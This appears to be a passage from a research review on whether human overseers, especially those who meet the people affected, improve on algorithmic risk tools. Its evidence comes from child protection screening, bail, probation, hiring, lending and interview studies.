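Cheng and colleagues also asked how staff decisions changed the gap between Black and white children. They compared what staff had decided with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every case scoring 15 or more. The county then objected to the dataset, partly because one child could appear under several identifiers, and supplied a new one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*. The percentages are shares of children whose cases were, or would have been, investigated:

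| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset: tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| First dataset: staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| New dataset: tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| New dataset: staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| New dataset: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The new dataset supported the main finding but not the earlier comparison of accuracy. In the first dataset, the tool alone agreed with later outcomes (removal from home or another report) in 51.0% of cases and staff in 46.5%. In the new one, the tool agreed in 48.4% and staff in 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that the data don't show which is more accurate. The measure is also doubtful, because an investigation affects whether a child is later removed or reported again.

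The new data also made the racial comparison less even, because the hypothetical rule would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. The two therefore differ in how many families they reach as well as which ones. The cut-off of 15 produced one of the widest racial gaps of those Cheng and colleagues tried on the first dataset, but staff had a narrower gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

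Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never designed the tool for use without people. Using data from 2010 to 2020, they compared staff who had the tool with staff before its introduction and found that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from 11. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool. Fogliato and colleagues studied a shorter period and found no effect on the gap.

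The two comparisons serve different purposes. Rittenhouse and colleagues show what a county that already has staff can expect if it adds a tool. Judging oversight requires comparing the tool with people to the tool without them, which has to be simulated if no agency has used the tool alone. This comparison has practical relevance because advocates quoted in a report published by the Pulitzer Center worry that other agencies may use such tools with little or no human intervention. Both findings could be true if the tool reduces some of the staff's biases and the staff reduce some of the tool's.

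However, a narrower gap doesn't by itself mean that the overrides corrected errors. If Black children in the county faced greater danger on average, for example because of poverty, closing the gap completely would leave some of them unprotected. We need evidence about what happened to the children to judge whether the overrides were right.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Hospital records provided such evidence in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial with 4,681 children that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which of the latest hotline reports to investigate. They read out the hotline worker's account of the call, looked up the family's history and discussed the case until they agreed. They investigated about 30% of reports.

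For a random half of households, the team could also consult a tool similar to Allegheny's, which estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years and showed it as a score from 1 to 20. The screen showed no score for the other households. The tool drew mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. Staff could already look up nearly all of the information it used. Using the tool was voluntary, and according to the teams' notes, they used it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

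Grimon and Mills then counted hospital visits from 30 days after each child entered the trial. Children in the tool group had 21% fewer injury admissions, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17. On its own, this result falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six components in advance but not how to combine them. All six improved. The evidence for a benefit is reasonably good, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

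More surprisingly, the teams used the score to choose better among families with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Children whose cases they closed had fewer of the worrying hospital visits afterwards than children whose cases were closed in the control group. Nobody had investigated either set of children, so the difference must come from which cases the teams closed. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11% of children in the tool group, compared with 6% in the control group.

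The discussion notes suggest how this happened. With the tool, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills think that the score saved people the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This explanation fits the results, but it depends on small shifts in vocabulary, and the researchers can't rule out that any score, whatever its value, would have prompted the teams to think more about the past.

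The trial randomised access to the tool, and every team had the call narrative and the records. Its main result is therefore that a score helps people who already know the case. Whether those people improved on the tool is a different question, and the law did not allow Grimon and Mills to let the tool decide alone. They simulated it from the control group instead:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the tool would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams.
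2. Where the tool and the team would have made the same decision, they used the child's actual hospital record.
3. Where the team had investigated and the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the tool, because it treats those investigations as useless.
4. Where the team had closed the case and the tool would have investigated, they reduced the child's recorded harm by a fixed amount, the same for every child, and tried a range of amounts.

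Teams with the tool did better than this generous version of the tool alone, as long as an investigation reduced harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is plausible, since children who entered foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. But the difference between the teams and the simulated tool was within the margin of error, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is too strong. The simulation is good evidence against handing these decisions to this particular tool, since even favourable assumptions gave it no clear advantage, but it is weaker evidence that the teams' overrides made children safer.

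A separate comparison supports the teams' decisions. Among children with the maximum score of 20 whose cases the teams closed, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control-group mean when the teams had no tool, and only 0.1 above it when they did (p = 0.070 for the difference). When teams could see the score and still chose not to investigate a very high-scoring child, they were usually right that the child was in no unusual danger, so forcing them to investigate every such case would have achieved little.

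Grimon and Mills also simulated the effect on different groups. The tool alone would have investigated considerably more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it, with no sign of a matching reduction in harm. The results for Black children are less certain because the trial included only 170 of them. The tool appeared to cut health disparities by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant. (Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant result, which turned out to come from a problem with a statistical command.)

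The teams' advantage came partly from the tool's design. The partner agency deliberately gave the tool a narrow set of inputs, and the text of new reports never reached the servers it ran on. If a system could read the hotline worker's account, the same teams would have much less information beyond what the system had, and they might add less, or nothing.

### Information without presence

None of the people who made these decisions had met the family. In Allegheny the caseworkers had spoken to the caller, but the supervisors who made the final decisions worked from a written report. The Colorado teams worked from someone else's notes of the call. All these remote overseers still distinguished between cases that had the same score. So distance does not prevent corrective overrides when the overseer has a detailed file and an account of what has just happened.

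A detailed file doesn't guarantee good overrides either. Skitka's students had the correct gauges in front of them, and in a later trial of software for heart sounds, physicians who could hear the recordings still followed a failing system. The hotline staff had several advantages over both groups. Allegheny's caseworkers formed a view before they saw the score, and Colorado's teams heard the whole allegation first and had to agree among themselves. A quarter of the Colorado discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. A reviewer who had the same file but only 40 seconds to read it might do no better than the clerk.

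Neither county tested reviewers who lacked access to the case. No team in Colorado received a score without the file, and Allegheny's staff always had both. The claim that output-only reviewers can't pick out individual errors therefore rests on the argument from Bayes' rule, which is sound for a reviewer who sees nothing but the output. We can't tell from these studies how much of the file a reviewer needs.

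The studies provide even less evidence about the effect of meeting a family in person. The injuries that investigators found in Colorado show that a visit reveals facts that a team in a meeting room can't observe, and an interview might reveal others. But in both counties the visit came after the decision to investigate. Nobody compared staff who had met a family with staff who had only read about it, so the studies don't show how many of the remaining mistakes a meeting would have prevented, or how many new ones it would have caused.

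## Does meeting the person affected improve a judgement?

Psychologists have studied versions of this question since the 1950s, though most of the studies didn't involve overriding an algorithm. In these studies, a clinician or interviewer predicts what someone will do, and researchers later check the prediction. The results apply only indirectly to oversight, but an officer who reverses a rejection because of how an interview went relies on the same kind of impression.

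### Clinicians and formulas

Paul Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, compared two ways of making forecasts in a 1954 book. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines them. In the clinical method, a person combines the data by thinking it over, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. Both can start from the same data, including an interviewer's ratings, so a psychologist who interviews a patient, rates his hostility as 4 out of 7 and enters the 4 into an equation is using the mechanical method. The dispute is about who or what should combine the evidence, and a clinician who combines it badly may still be very good at collecting it.

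In a 1996 preface quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to reach the same result as the few available in 1954. The main evidence for this is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the meta-analysis that Dietvorst and colleagues cited. It found the mechanical method substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest showed little difference. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

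Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did less well relative to the equations when the data included a clinical interview. This is the opposite of what we would expect if contact supplied private information. The interviews may have misled the clinicians, or the equations may have made better use of the interviewers' ratings than the interviewers did. The studies with interviews also involved different patients and questions from those without. To find out whether interviews make people worse at forecasting, researchers need the same people to forecast with and without an interview.

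Oversight also differs from these contests because an overseer starts from the system's answer and needs to change only the wrong ones, whereas a clinician competing with an equation has to judge every case unaided. Someone who would lose the contest could still be a useful overseer if they intervened rarely and for good reasons.

### Interviews that made forecasts worse

In selection decisions, nobody normally finds out how the rejected people would have done. An exception arose by accident in 1979, when the Texas legislature ordered a medical school in Houston to take 50 extra students towards the end of that year's admissions. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews, in which interviewers choose what to ask each applicant. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that, after medical school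 and one postgraduate year, there were no meaningful differences between these students and the ones the school had originally chosen in drop-out rates, academic and clinical performance, or honours. The interviews seem to have been useless for predicting which applicants would do better, though that doesn't mean they did any harm.

Dana and colleagues then tested whether interviews can do harm. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's average grade in a particular semester. Each participant knew the other student's age, subject, year and courses, and interviewed them for 20 minutes. Before predicting, participants also learned the student's previous average grade, and that this was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Then 68 participants made a second prediction, about someone they had not interviewed, using the same kinds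 of background information.

The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation was .31 with an interview and .61 without one. If grades and predictions follow bell curves, a forecaster with a correlation of .31 would correctly pick the better of two students about 60% of the time, and one with .61 about 71% of the time. Participants would have done slightly better, at .65, if they had used each student's previous average, which they were given, as the prediction.

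In one group of interviews, participants could ask only questions with two possible answers. After a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully and based each answer on the first letters of the last two words of the question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes, and otherwise it was no. For example, a student asked "Do you study every night?" would say no, because E and N are in different halves, even if the student did study every night.

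None of the interviews broke down, even when the answers were random. Participants who heard random answers rated the information as no less valuable than participants who heard truthful answers did (3.31 against 3.00 on a four-point scale, not a significant difference), and their predictions were no less accurate. A third group could ask any kind of question and got honest answers, but their predictions reached a correlation of only .29, so the restriction to two-answer questions doesn't explain the poor results.

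### Why random answers made sense

Dana and colleagues attribute the confidence to "sensemaking", the tendency to fit a coherent story to whatever one hears. In their example, a job candidate thought she had arrived five minutes early, while the panel believed she was 25 minutes late and admired her composure. None of the panel's questions tested that impression, and they could equally have concluded that she was arrogant. Unstructured interviews make sensemaking easy because interviewers who hear something unexpected can adjust the story and choose the next question to suit it.

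They propose a second mechanism, dilution, to explain the loss of accuracy. People who receive a lot of irrelevant detail rely less on the good evidence they already have. A previous average of 2.9 is informative but dull, and it probably seems less important than it is after 20 minutes with a lively, organised student.

Participants could not reliably predict which students' grades would rise or fall, and those who tried seem to have misjudged other students in the process. Among the seven results they had to predict, the student with the lowest previous average, 2.81, went on to earn 3.35, and another fell from 3.28 to 3.08. Interviews are tempting because an interviewer who could spot such changes in advance would beat the formula.

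Seven results are very few, however, and the second study suggests that the size of the harm depended heavily on who the students were. In that study, 64 new participants watched recorded interviews with eight other students instead of conducting their own:

| | Prediction with interview | Prediction without interview | Previous average alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants conducted the interview | .31 | .61 | .65 |
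| Participants watched a recording | .28 | .26 | .37 |

Watching an interview neither helped nor hurt, but the table doesn't show that distance protects people from misleading impressions. The accuracy of predictions made without an interview fell from .61 to .26, although participants made them the same way in both studies. Differences between the two groups of people must explain that fall, and could also explain why the harm disappeared. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two studies, predictions with interviews were still significantly less accurate than those without.

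The sensemaking result held up better. Half of the recordings contained only random answers, and viewers again rated them as highly as the truthful ones. Dana and colleagues then told the viewers that half of the recordings were random and asked which kind they had seen. The viewers recognised 29 of the 32 truthful interviews, but also took 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful. So people can find meaning in random answers even when they neither ask the questions nor meet the person. In a third study, the researchers described the methods to 169 students and asked which they would prefer for making accurate predictions. Of these students, 57% ranked a random interview above no interview.

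### What an overseer could ask instead

Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews in screening decisions. This advice is sensible for decisions like the one they tested, a forecast for which a good predictor was already available. It matters less for the housing claim, which depends on a present fact that payslips can confirm. If the claimant had answered at random, the officer would have noticed when no payslips turned up.

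The seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting broken legs, they would be more accurate than formulas, and they usually aren't. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument counts all errors equally. An interviewer who catches a few disastrous mistakes but makes many trivial ones could be worth having despite being less accurate overall. Dana and colleagues accept this in theory, but doubt that interviewers can find the rare telling fact without also raising many false alarms.

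Personnel psychologists usually reply that the interview format is to blame. In a structured interview, the employer works out what the job requires and prepares questions to match, often of the form "tell me about a time when...". In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the average correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, the higher-rated of two applicants would be the better worker about 64% of the time after structured interviews and 56% after unstructured ones. Of all the selection methods the researchers compared, structured interviews had the highest average correlation, ahead of tests of job knowledge (.40) and cognitive ability (.31).

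These estimates are lower than those psychologists used for decades, which were .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones. Employers hire only some applicants, so a study may include a narrower range of people than applied, which lowers the correlation. Earlier meta-analyses corrected for this narrowing using figures from studies of applicants. But about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom employers had mostly chosen by other means, so there was usually much less narrowing to correct for. Results also vary widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that in about one setting in ten, the true correlation is below .18 for structured interviews and below zero for unstructured ones.

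A correlation of .42 still doesn't show that an overseer should interview anyone, because averages for interviews alone don't measure how much an interview adds to the file and the system's output. Dana's participants reached a correlation of .31 with an interview, but .61 without it. Dana and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of structured questions. An interviewer who asks only prepared questions may never hear about an unusual fact that should change the decision. A benefit agency could add "Does anyone else's money go through this account?" to its list, but it would know to ask only after meeting a few claimants whose accounts were used for a relative's money.

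### When a hearing moves to video

Courts allow a useful comparison because the same judges may hear some people in person and others by video, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a court moves its bail hearings to video in July and the average bail rises from $10,000 to $12,000. Judges may be harsher to people on a screen. But the police may also have arrested people for more serious offences that summer, or defendants may no longer be able to whisper to a lawyer who is now in another building. Murder cases provide a partial check if they stayed in person. If bail in those cases rose by 15% over the same months, most of the 20% rise in the other cases probably has nothing to do with video.

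Even if video did cause the rise, the new decisions would not necessarily be worse. The selective labels problem makes it hard to judge them one by one, since nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court. Random assignment would solve part of this problem. Suppose a court randomly assigned 1,000 defendants to each type of hearing. In person, judges detain 200, and 120 of those released miss court. By video, judges detain 300, and 118 of those released miss court. The video hearings led to 100 more detentions and prevented only two missed dates, so they made decisions worse on almost any view of how bad detention is compared with a missed date. If only 60 people in the video group missed court, the extra 100 detentions would have prevented 60 missed dates, and whether the decisions were worse would depend on how bad it is to detain someone who would have come to court.

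Video may also change what the person affected does, which researchers would miss if they studied only the judge's decisions. Suppose 100 people facing deportation have hearings in person. Sixty apply to stay, and the judge grants half of the applications, so 30 stay. Another 100 appear by video, find the procedure confusing and struggle to speak to a lawyer, and only 40 apply. The judge again grants half, so 20 stay. The grant rate is the same in both groups, but ten more people in the video group have to leave. If those who gave up had all had hopeless cases, the judge would have granted 30 of the 40 applications, and the same number would have stayed. Similarly, a claimant challenging an automated decision might leave out an important fact because the video call keeps cutting out. The overseer could then uphold a wrong rejection despite correctly weighing the evidence presented.

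### Does not seeing the person prevent bias?

A claimant's expensive phone could influence an officer who meets them, but not a caseworker who sees only their bank statements. Remote review has an advantage if impressions of a person's belongings, face or accent lead to more harmful overrides than corrective ones.

Figures on hiring give this argument some support. In the data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, white applicants on average received higher interview ratings than Black applicants, by .32 standard deviations in unstructured interviews and .23 in structured ones. The difference is consistent with free conversation leaving more room for prejudice, although the figures can't separate prejudice from other causes. But the largest gap, .79, was on tests of cognitive ability, which don't require anyone to see the applicant, so removing face-to-face contact doesn't guarantee more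 equal results.

A large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows what can happen when overseers have only a profile. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited professionals in human resources and banking to choose whom to hire or lend to. The experiment had three stages, which the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* sets out in detail:

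1. In Italy and Germany, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence, which the researchers called an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.
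3. The 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no system to advise them, some had the fair one and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, or how much a chosen borrower had repaid.

The professionals never saw or spoke to an applicant, but every profile stated gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, and its bias was visible on the screen, which showed how each characteristic affected the grade. In one example, "Male" had two plus signs and "Female" had two minus signs.

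Gaudeul and colleagues found that the warning did not change how much the professionals relied on the advice, and that they were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without advice, the professionals had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

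The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, and conclude that the professionals overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Before the task, 60% had said that they preferred German applicants, although Italians tended to prefer Italians. These stated preferences influenced choices about as much with the fair system as with the generic one or none.

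*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes in its summary that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim is well supported, but the second needs more care because the experiment compared people who had a system with people who had none. Judging the overseers would require comparing their choices with those the generic system would have made alone. That system strongly favoured men, and the professionals followed it so loosely that they probably discriminated less than it would have, so even their poor oversight may have been better than none.

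So distance did not prevent bias, because the facts that prompted it were in the profile. The experiment can't show whether meeting the person would have made the bias worse, because no participant did. The setting was also artificial, and some participants questioned the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they were better than the system at judging individual cases, and they were least willing to rely on it for "soft" qualities. The students in Dana's study, including those who had heard random answers, were similarly confident about what they could learn from an interview.

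To protect claimants from this kind of bias, an agency would have to remove the details that could trigger it from the file as well as cancel the meeting. It may not be able to remove all of them, because a detail that is irrelevant to one question may be needed for another. For example, a claimant's nationality has no bearing on whose wages went through her account, but it may determine whether she is eligible for the benefit.

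## Do officials who deal with people directly override algorithms better?

The evidence comes from single workplaces, where researchers studied officials who can depart from an algorithm's score and what happened when they did. There is no direct comparison of overseers with and without contact with the people affected, so it helps to check how much contact these officials had when they decided. Some people in jobs that sound face-to-face work mostly from a report or a phone call.

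### Bail judges who decide before the hearing

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or get arrested again. For each case, they receive a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They can override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where the algorithm recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

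These judges were remote overseers even though they held hearings, because they generally decided from the report before speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. They then announced the decision at a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail, and typically asked no questions. Other officials had more contact with defendants. The jurisdiction interviewed defendants in person until the pandemic, and a pretrial services officer could add warnings to the report or recommend an override, which happened in about 8% of cases.

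Judges are hard to compare with the algorithm because their results depend on leniency as well as skill. There is also the problem of selective labels: nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if they had been released.

Angelova and colleagues account for differences in leniency between judges by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in outcomes then comes from which defendants the judge released, rather than how many.

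To estimate the unseen outcomes, they rely on the court's rota, which assigns cases within a shift more or less at random. Suppose that, among the defendants the algorithm would release, one judge releases 80%, and 12% of those released get into trouble. Another judge releases 90%, and 13% get into trouble. Because both judges had similar defendants, we can extend the trend to a judge who releases everyone and estimate that 14% would get into trouble. The same estimate applies to the algorithm, since it would have released them all.

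In the actual data, the algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants. By this method, an estimated 13.8% of them would have missed court or been arrested if released. The judges released a similar share, 83%, but 15.9% of the people they released missed court or were arrested. If the judges had released everyone, the estimate is 14.7%, or about 147 out of 1,000 defendants. The actual number was about 132 per 1,000, with 170 detained. Those 170 detentions therefore stopped about 15 people from missing court or being arrested. Detaining 170 people at random would have stopped about 25, and following the algorithm about 32. These figures are rough. Another way of extending the line gives 13.5% instead of 14.7%, but that would mean the judges' detentions stopped even fewer people.

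Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than chance. The second figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. Both estimates depend heavily on the rota. Without it, the researchers could only make best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

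### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the study compares a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm with a group that had a better chance of beating it. At the same release rate, defendants released by the weaker group had a misconduct rate 3.5 points higher than those released by the algorithm, while the better group's rate was 1.5 points lower. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants with similar values on the algorithm's inputs. Experience, political party and legal training made no clear difference, though former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the better group.

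This suggests that the groups differed in how they used private information. To check, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone, which shows what the judges would have done if they had responded to those inputs in their usual way. The better judges outperformed the model of their own behaviour and the weaker judges underperformed theirs, so reacting to other information improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

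Details that the researchers could code from the pretrial reports explain only a small part of the gap between the better and weaker judges. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, which are weak indicators of risk. They were also more lenient when the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, which does predict misconduct. So a judge could neglect useful information even when an official closer to the defendant had written it down. In a survey, the weaker judges also gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

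The weaker judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing murder or another serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change.

The better judges were also 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of these judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release comes from the supervision they ordered.

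The judges in this study had hardly met the defendants, so the study is better evidence about people who override from a file than about the effect of meeting defendants. The file contained facts that the algorithm did not use, but most judges still made the decisions worse.

### Kentucky, where judges decided by phone

Bail judges in Kentucky had even less contact with defendants. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and worked out a risk score, then phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

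Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. The formula for the scores stayed the same, and judges could already ask for the risk level before the law changed, so the recommendation gave most of them no new information about the defendant. Decisions without money bail still rose by about 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones, though they should have stayed much the same if judges cared only about information.

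Some of that rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. But Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone accounts for an increase of 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Consistent with this, release without money bail rose by about 15 points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without a score.

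Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. People can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a defendant is detained unnecessarily. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of getting into trouble if released, and the judge would receive 20 units of blame if that happened. Release then carries an expected 2 units of blame. Money bail carries a 50% chance that the defendant stays in jail, which the judge considers as bad as 3 units of blame. That is equivalent to an expected 1.5 units, so the judge sets money bail. If an official recommendation to release halves the blame, the expected blame from release falls to 1 unit, and the judge releases the defendant even though the predicted risk hasn't changed.

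Judges still often overrode the recommendation. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, though following the tool in every case would have raised it by 37 points. This change is smaller than the one Albright found, partly because many people who receive money bail pay it and go home. In a presentation of the research, Albright notes that judges also departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. This is reason to suspect some of the overrides, but Albright's main results describe which decisions judges made and do not show whether the overrides corrected the tool's errors.

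### Probation officers change risk levels

Probation officers are a better test of whether direct contact improves overrides, since supervising people is their job. In the US federal system, they score each person on 15 risk factors, and the total puts the person in one of four risk levels. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval. The usual argument for allowing this is that an officer who investigates someone thoroughly will learn things no checklist covers.

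Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, tested that argument on 259,571 people. Officers overrode 10.6% of the levels, nearly always upwards, and the adjusted levels predicted new arrests less well than the original ones. The people whose levels they changed had lower scores than average to begin with, and the police arrested fewer of them:

| | Everyone | Override at the officer's discretion | Override under the policy on sex offences |
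|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all people | 100% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Average risk score (0 to 18) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| New arrest within two years | 18.9% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

The table alone can't show that the officers were wrong, because someone with a score of 6 could be riskier than others with that score and still less risky than the average person. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58,524 assessments, which found that people with an override reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level. On average, the officers had not picked out people who were riskier than their scores suggested.

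Several Canadian studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that overrides reduced accuracy. In most of them, officers mainly raised risk levels, so excessive caution could fully explain the result. But in one study of 3,646 people, officers lowered the level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and the original levels were still better predictors in those cases. A study of young offenders in Ohio found a decline in accuracy that was too small to be statistically significant.

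This is the most direct evidence that contact doesn't guarantee good overrides, but it has three weaknesses. First, just over half of the federal overrides followed a policy for certain groups, such as people convicted of sex offences, so they may reflect the policy more than officers' own observations. Second, a higher level brings closer supervision. If that prevents crimes, a good override will look like a mistake because the person isn't arrested. Third, the outcome measure counts every arrest equally, whereas an officer may reasonably accept many unnecessary upgrades to avoid missing one rape.

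### Managers and lenders with something to add

Employers face a version of the bail problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job, such as a yellow over a green.

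Hoffman and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing managers who had similar applicants. Suppose two managers each have 20 green and 20 yellow applicants for ten jobs. One hires ten greens, and the other hires six greens and four yellows. If the second manager saw something in those four that the test had missed, that manager's ten hires should stay in the job at least as long as the other's. In fact, managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. The test itself had increased the time that new workers stayed by about 15%.

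An exception isn't always an override, because the green applicant may have turned the job down. A workplace that green applicants avoid might also be one that people leave quickly, which would make its manager look worse than they are. The researchers compared managers in several ways and found the same pattern. They argue that managers weren't accepting shorter service in exchange for workers who were better in other ways. If managers were relying on interviews, the result fits the evidence that unstructured interviews mislead people, but the researchers did not compare hiring with and without interviews.

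The best evidence in favour of discretion comes from trade credit, where a supplier lets business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied lenders who already used a company's automated credit scores for their monthly decisions. The researchers worked with the company to give a random half of the lenders a slider for building their own judgement into the score. According to Sutherland's summary in *Technology is changing lending* (2021), the slider led lenders to depart from the recommended credit limits, and larger falls in late payment and bigger orders followed.

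The experiment randomised who got the slider, so it provides stronger evidence than a comparison of managers who differ in how often they make exceptions. It doesn't show whether the lenders' knowledge of their customers explains the result, because every lender kept whatever relationships they already had. The lenders probably did know things that the model didn't, since they made a new decision every month and could see what each customer ordered. But we would also expect bigger orders if lenders simply raised some customers' limits.

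*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on the effect of knowledge. It examines small-business loans at a Chinese lender where loan officers made the final decision after an AI model's recommendation. The study used the officers' written comments to identify their "soft" information, such as family support for the business or an explanation for a lawsuit. The more soft information went into a decision, the more profit the officer added compared with following the AI's recommendation. Officers added less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

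The officer in the housing case learned similar facts from the claimant, and they don't necessarily require a meeting. Liu studied more than 30,000 loan contracts from another Chinese small-business lender and describes loan officers who collected soft information by phone. If a loan officer can find out by phone why a borrower's cash flow dipped, a remote overseer could too, provided the job allows time for the call.

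### Officials who almost never disagree

Some officials who can question people in person still hardly ever override the algorithm. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to recommend whether to detain people it has arrested. According to The Intercept (2020), its New York office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017. A lawsuit against the agency claimed that about 40% of these detainees who came before an immigration judge won release on bond.

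This appears to be the closest anyone has come to comparing overseers with different amounts of contact, although the judges saw the detainees later, in a different role and with other evidence, and only some detainees may have reached a hearing. The 40% figure also comes from one side in a court case. Still, it suggests that the officers could have found many more people to release if they had been looking.

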